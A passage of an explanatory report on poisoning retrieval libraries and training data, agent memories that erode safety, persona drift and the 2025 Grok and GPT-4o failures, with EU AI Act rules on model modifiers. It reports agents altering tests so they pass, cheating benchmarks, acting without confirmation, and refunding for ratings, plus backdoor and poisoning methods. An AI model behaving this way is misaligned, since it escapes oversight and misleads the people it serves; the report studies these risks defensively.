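Voting helped every model, because one false passage can corrupt only its own group. Telling the models to be sceptical worked well for all but Mistral, the weakest of the four. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly every attack when it compared the passages with what it had learned in training. That result may not hold for a hospital's private formulary, which the model would not have seen in training.

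An attack counts as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response. A model that mentioned the false claim to reject it would count as fooled, so some of the success rates are probably too high.

### System design and the trouble with filters

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested different systems built around the same model, GPT-5-mini. For each of 921 questions, he planted one CorruptRAG passage in a library of 2.68 million. An ordinary system, which puts ten retrieved passages in one prompt, gave the false answer 81.9% of the time. This is close to the 83% that Zhurekbay and colleagues measured for the same attack and model, although their system retrieved five passages.

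The rate fell to 24.4% in a system where the model could write code to search and compare a much larger body of text on the topic. Both systems were about 92% accurate without the attack. Seeing more genuine evidence may have lowered the rate, but the systems differed in several ways.

A more elaborate design was not always better. Korn also tested a debate in which ten copies of the model each received one passage and argued about the answer. The debate failed to answer 41.4% of the questions even when the passages contained no planted information. His version differed from the original design, which may explain some of these failures.

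Published results on filtering the library can be misleading. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found at least eight in which the planted passages contained the exact question being asked. A filter can learn to spot the repeated question instead of the false claim. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages, the search program still found 93% of them, and the share that their version of a published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

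Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report a false alarm rate for the filter as its designers would use it. A hospital would need that figure because every false alarm could keep staff from seeing a genuine guideline.

### How many training documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a huge training set does not dilute the effect of a few bad documents. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

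A set of 250 documents was enough at every size, while 100 was not. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it made no difference. For a 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

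The figure of 250 may not apply to false facts. A trigger phrase rarely appears in clean data, so nothing in the training contradicts the backdoor, whereas a false drug dose is contradicted by every document that gives the right one. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to treat false facts as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with more needed for absurd facts. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well. But these experiments changed the beliefs of a finished model, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from training a model from scratch.

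Medical misinformation can do harm even when it makes up a very small share of the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put medical misinformation into a widely used training set. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a share of 0.001% raised harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard tests unchanged. Their supplement shows that the names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms in the data, so there might be little in the data to contradict a false claim about an uncommon drug.

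### The closest comparisons of the two routes

No published study appears to have compared the damage an attacker does by planting a false claim in training data with the damage from planting the same claim in a document library. Two experiments come fairly close.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni et al., 2025) tested three models on 900 questions, using passages in which a key fact had been replaced with a plausible falsehood. The models received each passage in the context, through a small LoRA addition trained on it, or both ways. All three gave the false answer more often with the passage in context than after training. Using both methods produced the most false answers.

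However, the training was very light. The model was trained once on each passage, along with one reworded copy and three question-answer pairs. The same procedure also failed to teach much true information. On questions about recent news, Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% correctly without help, 20.3% after training and 69.8% with the article in its context. When an attacker has only one document, placing it in the model's context is more effective than training on it. But training on thousands of documents, as in *Believe It or Not*, can be as effective as a prompt in ordinary use, and its effect can persist better when the model is challenged.

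*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared malicious instructions with poisoned fine-tuning. Both attacks aimed to make models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. The table gives the percentage of patient cases in which a model made each recommendation.

| Model and recommendation | Untouched | Malicious prompt | Clean training | Poisoned training |
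|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.1 | 6.5 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.5 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drugs | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, dangerous drugs | 3.0 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |

The two attacks did similar damage partly because of how the experiment was designed. Yang and colleagues used a malicious prompt to generate the poisoned training answers, so the trained models were learning to copy the prompted one. The prompt was also a direct instruction to the model, which gives an attacker more control than only being able to add a document to the collection the model retrieves from.

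### The two kinds of poisoning side by side

| | Poisoned library | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | A page that the search program indexes | Data that a developer will use in a later training run |
| How much text it takes | One document per question in recent attacks | About 250 documents for a backdoor, often thousands for a false fact |
| Questions affected | Those that retrieve the document | Any that draw on the false fact, with or without a document |
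| How to find it | Read the pages behind a wrong answer | Question the model or examine its weights |
| How to remove it | Delete the page and anything copied from it | Restore an older model or train again without the data |

Suppose someone wants the hospital's assistant to give ten times the correct dose of a rarely used drug. By the library route, the attacker needs to get one page into the guideline collection. A nurse's question about the drug may then retrieve both the false page and the real formulary. The chance of a wrong answer is

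P(wrong) = P(page retrieved) × P(model follows it, once retrieved).

With invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the assistant would give the wrong dose 45% of the time. The page can also corrupt answers to related questions that retrieve it, but a question about another drug usually won't retrieve it.

Once somebody notices the error, the pharmacist can look at the pages the assistant used, see that two disagree, and delete the false one. Lu and colleagues mention two tools, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, for tracing a bad answer to its source. Deleting the page corrects the next answer, unless the assistant has already saved the false dose in its notes.

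An attacker who uses the training route has to corrupt the data before the hospital or its supplier trains the model. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes on 47,457 questions and answers, and 2,000 of them contain the false dose. That is 4.2% of the data, so a pharmacist who reads 100 random examples has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the attack needed only 250 false examples, her chance would drop to 41%. She would also have to recognise that the dose was wrong.

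If nobody catches the false dose, the assistant no longer needs the search program to find it. The assistant might use it to calculate an infusion or a stock order, much as Llama used the false oven temperature in a bakery's budget. It might also mention the drug where it isn't relevant. When one version of the training left out the ordinary web pages, a model that had learned false information about a treatment for motor neurone disease brought it up in advice on careers in health policy.

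When a wrong dose comes from training data, the pharmacist has no page to trace it to. General medical tests probably won't reveal the problem, since GPT-4o scored about as well on them after poisoned training as after clean training. Yang and colleagues found that heavily poisoned models had larger LoRA weights, but shrinking those weights removed only part of the damage. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the facts that Slocum and colleagues had implanted. This worked partly because their synthetic documents kept describing the facts as surprising, which a careful attacker would avoid.

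The hospital can remove its own LoRA training and start again with clean data, but it can't do that if the false dose was in the data the supplier used to build the model. More training on clean data may help, since it gradually weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but the effect varied. The hospital could also put the correct formulary page in the context. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would often override a lightly trained error, but that a model trained on thousands of documents containing the false dose might still produce arguments for it.

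Checking the answer itself doesn't require knowing how the false dose got there. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged were false alarms. A hospital could more simply have ordinary software compare each dose with the formulary before the nurse sees it, so an attacker would have to corrupt the formulary too.

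## Agents that learn by storing their experience

An agent that keeps notes on harmless work can become much more likely to carry out harmful requests, even though its weights stay the same and nobody has tampered with its memory. In one experiment, notes from routine programming cut a coding agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%. Deleting such notes undoes the change, but the agent also loses whatever it had learned from them.

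*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied agents that improve by storing memories and agents that improve by training on tasks they set themselves. Both kinds became less safe. The paper can't show which method is worse, because the two kinds of agent used different models and mostly faced different tests.

### Strategies from routine programming

The memory test used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and turned its attempts into strategies for later tasks. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it to write 160 malicious programs, such as ransomware.

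| | No memory | Memory | Memory with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Software problems solved | 46% | 60% | 60% |

With memory, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on a quarter of the requests. It wrote code for them, but the code did not count as a successful attack. The warning, which said that the memories were only for reference and that the agent had to decide for itself, recovered 12.5 of the 45 lost points without making the agent worse at its job. The agent's gain in skill was seven more problems solved out of 50, which may have been the same 50 it had practised on.

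The agent's instructions changed along with its memories. The original instructions said only that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the later ones also told it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. This resembles the instruction to continue that made Gemini imitate harmful documents, although the agent's memories contained nothing harmful. Testing the agent with the new instructions and an empty memory would have shown how much the wording contributed.

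In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. After the agents collected experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, harmful requests succeeded more often with all seven models. To control for prompt length, the researchers also tested five of the models with the memories replaced by extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that succeeded.

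| Model | No memory | Memory | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase in unsafe behavior, and retrieving more memories at once increased it further. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned unsafe, they found that the memories mostly described how to complete tasks and gave no guidance on when to stop. Some of the increase came from the agents becoming more competent. In up to 39% of the household cases they read, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed.

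Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the damage, but they also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

### Notes that drop the circumstances

An agent can store a full transcript of its work or write a short note about it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, mainly in Claude models. The agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

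In new sessions, the researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. Each task contained a problem that the agent could have found by checking. Without memory, the agents acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With its own notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Agents given transcripts of the same chores acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of attempts.

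A simple model explains why notes can be worse. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in the original setting, c₀. A full note records "act without asking, in c₀", and a shortened one records only "act without asking". An agent that follows the full note literally does no harm. If it follows the shortened note, its rate of harmful action is

P(x ≠ c₀),

the chance that a new task x comes from a different setting. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

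Transcripts record the setting in which the agent acted, so any harm they cause must come from the agent generalizing too far from them. On tasks that required a batch of decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether its memory stored transcripts or notes. Screening out broad notes wouldn't solve the problem, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it caused.

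The same thing happened when agents learned a skill. They practised on outdated software tests, where updating the test was the right repair. They were then given correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82.3% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with transcripts.

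Newer models were not always safer. On a separate benchmark where the only way to pass is to cheat, notes from test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by four points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose from 18% to 19%.

A hospital could create such a note by accident. A nurse relabelling shelves might tell the assistant to stop asking for confirmation, and the assistant might later change an infusion order without asking.

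### Repeating what earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would copy past behaviour that had pleased customers. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case showed the model three past successes and three failures, with their ratings, and then a new request.

In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent refunded their latest order. Its memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and a 2% rate for explaining the policy. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot in the chest, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services.

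The seven models gave no unsafe answers without memory, but with memory they gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues write that leading models, including GPT-5, put past success ahead of people's interests in more than 60% of cases. Their counts for one run don't support this claim for GPT-5, which gave unsafe answers in 14 of the 40 cases (35%), compared with 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

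These cases were also unusually tempting. The instructions for the service agent defined success as a rating of at least 90 out of 100, and the memory showed that honest answers almost never reached that score. The test therefore measures whether a model will override a bad target, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary history would mislead a model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave a 40-case test of the same design to eleven newer models. They also tried adding a safety reminder to the prompt. Averaging their results over the eleven models gives these percentages of unsafe answers:

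| Subject | No memory | Memory | Memory with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition. GPT-5.2 with memory gave them in every sales and service case, half the medical cases and none of the financial cases. The reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe sales answers but did not reduce its unsafe service answers, and it slightly increased Kimi K2's unsafe sales answers. Each subject had only ten cases, though, so a change of ten percentage points in one model represents a single answer.

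Ten of the eleven models gave some unsafe sales answers even without memory, so memory was not responsible for all the misconduct. Shao and colleagues had suggested that models resist bad memories better in medicine and finance because the stakes are higher. The newer results fit that suggestion for finance but only weakly for medicine, where most models gave unsafe answers in at least half the cases.

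Stored experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit their own file of standing instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and their success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. About a third of Moltbook's most popular posts discussed safety, so the agents had read many warnings.

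### A sudden collapse and a gradual decline

In the longest memory test by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent handled 100 simulated requests and stored the rating for each. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

With a self-training method called Absolute Zero, the share of safe answers to harmful requests instead fell steadily over 200 training steps. In this method, a model invents programming problems, solves them and earns rewards for correct solutions.

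The measurements can't establish that safety declines suddenly with memory and gradually with training. The memory curve comes from a single run with ten test questions at each point, so one changed answer moves it by ten percentage points. The training curve rests on 400 requests, but the researchers smoothed it, which would blur any sudden drop. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, safety fell soon after the agents began storing memories and did not recover. A hospital that monitors its assistant should expect that safety could decline either suddenly or gradually.

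The feedback may also have been unusually bad. The rating instructions printed in the paper are for a sales test, where the agent gets high marks only if it lies about a drone. If the refund test used a similar rule, its agent was learning from a customer who rewarded misconduct.

Shao and colleagues tested both routes with the malicious programming requests, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

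| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | 46.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Self-training | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Self-training | 32.5 | 5.0 |

Memory lowered refusal rates by more percentage points, but self-training removed a larger proportion of the refusals. Neither measure is enough to tell which method weakens refusals more, because a model that starts out refusing only 31% of requests can't lose 45 points, and refusals that were already unreliable may be easier to remove. Qwen2.5-72B started with weaker refusals than Qwen3-Coder-480B and lost a larger proportion of them through memory, which suggests that the starting model matters as much as the method.

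The researchers tried to repair one self-trained model by training it further on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Its share of safe answers on the general set of 400 harmful requests rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. That gain is 13 requests, few enough to be noise, so it is only weak evidence that the repair worked better than the warning did for memory.

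The researchers also examined the problems and solutions one model had generated for itself and found nothing harmful in them. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the correct solutions, its share of safe answers fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original self-training and 70.5% before either. This agrees with the other evidence that training on harmless data can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers did not test storing the same solutions as memories for the same model, which would have provided a matched comparison with fine-tuning.

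### Leaving the default character in a long conversation

An agent's past replies can influence it even without stored notes, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how this can lead a model away from its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a hermit and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. For each model, they subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for its normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its current activity resembles its usual character.

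The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing conversations, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Models that had drifted further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Drift does not always cause harm, however, since a model can drift into a harmless role.

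The drift was also reversible. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so the current subject mattered more than the model's previous position. In one example, Qwen3-32B had adopted the role of an insider-trading broker and answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back towards the Assistant and then refused a question about fake passports in half the attempts.

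This is more reassuring for a hospital assistant that mostly handles discharge letters than for one that comforts patients. Stored memory is different because the software can put it back in the context before every task, so its influence may continue after the subject changes.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which stops the model's internal activity from moving too far from the Assistant. If h is the activity at one layer, v the direction of the axis and τ the lowest position allowed, the method replaces h with

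h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. With v of length one and τ = 5, a position of 7 stays as it is, while a position of 2 moves up to 5.

Capping cut Qwen's and Llama's harmful answers to 1,100 role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using those same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. When they replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, including the one with the suicidal user, capping also improved the replies.

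None of the three models was a leading commercial one, and all ran without extended reasoning. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital renting a commercial model wouldn't have. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on agents with stored memories.

### Whether deleting the memory restores the original behaviour

Deleting everything an agent has stored and restoring its original instructions should bring back its original behaviour, because the same weights then receive the same input as before. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) makes this point about commercial models, which keep nothing between requests unless the surrounding software resends it. The control used by Zhao and colleagues supports this, since success rates returned almost to their original level when other text replaced the memories.

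A partial reset is less reliable. Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers and let it accumulate memories under that description. A judge scored how strongly its answers showed the new style. The score was 2.0 originally and 7.0 with the new description and memories. Restoring the old description but keeping the memories brought it down only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

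(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment used only five test tasks. A follow-up with two other models also found large differences after the reset, but the mere presence of extra text in the context could have caused them.

Deleting some of the bad memories may not be enough either. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with biased memories to agents with neutral ones, and reports that even a small share of biased memories can cause nearly the full damage. A hospital that removes most of the misleading notes might therefore see little improvement.

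Removing what an agent has learned also requires finding every place it is stored. The Moltbook agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including log files, changes to their code and descriptions of skills. Agents can also write software tools and reuse them later. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, in which the second task required more care about security. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, often because the tool they had written for the first task was faulty. Deleting an agent's notes would not remove such a tool.

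Complete deletion can also make an agent less capable. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents with a correct memory record, a corrupted one or none. Removing the corrupted record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed for its task. The coding agent that had learned to solve 60% of its software problems would presumably go back to solving 46% if its memory were deleted.

Replacing a bad memory with a correct one would avoid this loss. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping an event record that the agent cannot alter and regularly checking the agent's changing notes against it. With such a record, the owner of the refund agent could remove the one misleading episode and rebuild the notes from the rest. Shao and colleagues did not test whether that would have reversed the collapse.

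## A prompt change and a training change that failed in public chatbots

In 2025, developers' changes caused two widely used chatbots to misbehave. xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages after a software update added old instructions to its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users after a new round of training. xAI shut Grok down after about 16 hours, while OpenAI fully withdrew its update about five days after starting to release it. The incidents suggest that a company can withdraw prompt instructions quickly, but also that a few badly chosen lines can reach every user with little testing.

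### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that prepares Grok's input. The update added instructions that the company had stopped using. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation.

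xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. It blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made the bot go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

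Gemini showed a similar pattern when harmful documents came with an instruction to continue them. In Grok's case, the harmful text came from users, and the old instructions encouraged Grok to match its tone. But xAI published no figures from its experiments, and Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting. Copying a thread's tone doesn't explain those well.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also blamed the training. Maginative reports that on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations can both be true. The instructions probably triggered the change, since xAI said the failure was independent of the underlying model. But the weights determine how a model responds to instructions, and another model might have ignored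 these.

xAI says it tests each new model by itself, then again as part of the bot, with its instructions and the kinds of users found on X. It did not say whether the July update went through any of this. The company promised new checks before release, which suggests that the old ones had missed the problem or did not cover this kind of change.

xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm on 8 July, then deleted the instructions and rebuilt the surrounding software. The 16 hours therefore measure the time until shutdown, not until repair. xAI gave no figure for how many people saw the posts. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, describes a lawyer who found Grok giving "millions of people on X" advice on how to break into his house and assault him, but this describes a possible audience and is not a count of readers.

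A similar failure had occurred in May. Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). The company restored the previous prompt and published its prompts online. Publishing them did not prevent the July failure, in which separate code added the harmful lines.

Deleting those lines did not undo all their effects. A week later, when people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" posts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the fix, another prompt edit that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. A hospital could have the same problem if its assistant's wrong answers ended up in documents the assistant later retrieved.

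### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the training failure. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

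The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is

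R = a × (main signal) + b × (user rating).

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight a = 0.8 and the user score has weight b = 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.50. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.55. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

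Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's total users as 500 million a week, but not the number who had used the faulty version.

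The prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, compared it with the one used after the rollback, and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday, so the two versions would probably have differed anyway. OpenAI also found cases where the model's memory of a user had made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

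### Comparing the two failures

| | Grok | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A software update added old instructions | New training, including a reward for users' ratings |
| Testing beforehand | Not disclosed for this update | Automated tests, expert trials and a small trial with users |
| How the company noticed | It saw the bot's replies the next morning | Monitoring and user feedback over a weekend |
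| How long it lasted | About 16 hours, until shutdown | About five days, from first release to full rollback |
| Possible audience | Millions of people on X | Some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users |
| How the company undid it | Disabled the bot, then deleted the instructions | Edited the prompt, then restored the previous model |

The difference in duration is weak evidence about prompts and training in general. Grok's failure was blatant and public. Flattery is harder to recognise and mostly happened in private conversations, so OpenAI took most of the five days to discover the problem.

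OpenAI's repair is better evidence about speed, because the company used both methods on the same fault. It changed the prompt on Sunday night, but restoring the old weights took another day. OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm but gave no measurements, and it still rolled back the weights.

The same speed makes mistakes easier. If someone changed a line in the hospital assistant's standing instructions one evening, every ward could be using the new version by morning. The hospital should therefore test such an edit as it would test a new model, and keep the previous version in case it needs to be restored. Training changes can also spread mistakes widely, though. OpenAI released its faulty update to its users within two days.

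Two incidents can't show whether prompt changes or training changes fail more often. These two are known because they went wrong, and a comparison would also require knowing how many changes of each kind the companies made without trouble.

### Fewer leading models to fine-tune

By late 2026, a hospital could not count on being able to fine-tune a leading commercial model. OpenAI was closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages:

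- from 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it could not start
- from 2 July, only those that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could train another
- from 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job

Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a version fine-tuned on the last day before the cut-off would run for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends replacing both with GPT-6 Luna, a general model. These changes move most of its customers towards prompting and retrieval.

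Tessl (2026), a software company, reported in its account of OpenAI's decision that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. These may not have included the newest versions. Anyone with the computing power can still fine-tune open models.

OpenAI's published schedule covers dates and replacements but does not explain how the company screens customers' training data or tests the tuned models. Screening for harmful text would miss part of the problem, because training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

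Customers are also becoming more responsible for checking their prompts. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own software. It scheduled its evaluation tools to close on the same day and directed customers to a separate program, Promptfoo. A hospital that adapts a model through its context therefore needs its own record of changes and its own safety tests.

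The hospital will need to repeat those tests when OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, and advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and the new model and compare the answers, speed and cost. The hospital should also include some harmful requests, because its prompt and documents may affect the new model's safety differently, just as DrugAgent's effect on safety varied between OpenAI models.

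### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An organisation that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the question.

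They make the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. As an indication, the Commission uses training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model. The modifier becomes a provider if

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model.

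If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

The hospital would fall far below this threshold. The Commission estimates the compute for many language models as 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. For full fine-tuning, P is the same before and after, so only the numbers of tokens matter. If each of the 47,457 questions and answers has 300 tokens and the hospital trains on them twice, D is about 28 million. One of the models in the Commission's examples learned from 36 trillion tokens. The hospital's share would be

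28 million / 36 trillion ≈ 0.00008%.

To reach a third, it would need about 420,000 times as much training.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This keeps the burden on small developers low, but compute is a poor guide to safety because even a very short training run can remove most of a model's refusals.

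The section on modification mentions neither prompts nor retrieval. For models without systemic risk, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, so adding a page to the context doesn't count. For models with systemic risk, the count can also include generating training data, but it still concerns training. The natural reading is that adapting a model through its context does not make the hospital a model provider. DEKRA, a certification company, also considers prompts, worked examples and narrow fine-tuning generally too minor to count, so the hospital would be in the same position under this rule whichever method it chose.

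Fine-tuning through a company's online service makes it harder to say who modified the model. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, so the company running the service might count as the modifier. The law firm Orrick writes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply.

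A modifier that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also have to assess and reduce that risk. Further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model under the guidelines, so an update like the one to GPT-4o would fall under the developer's existing duties. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, after both chatbot failures.

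The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

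### Legal duties that a prompt can trigger

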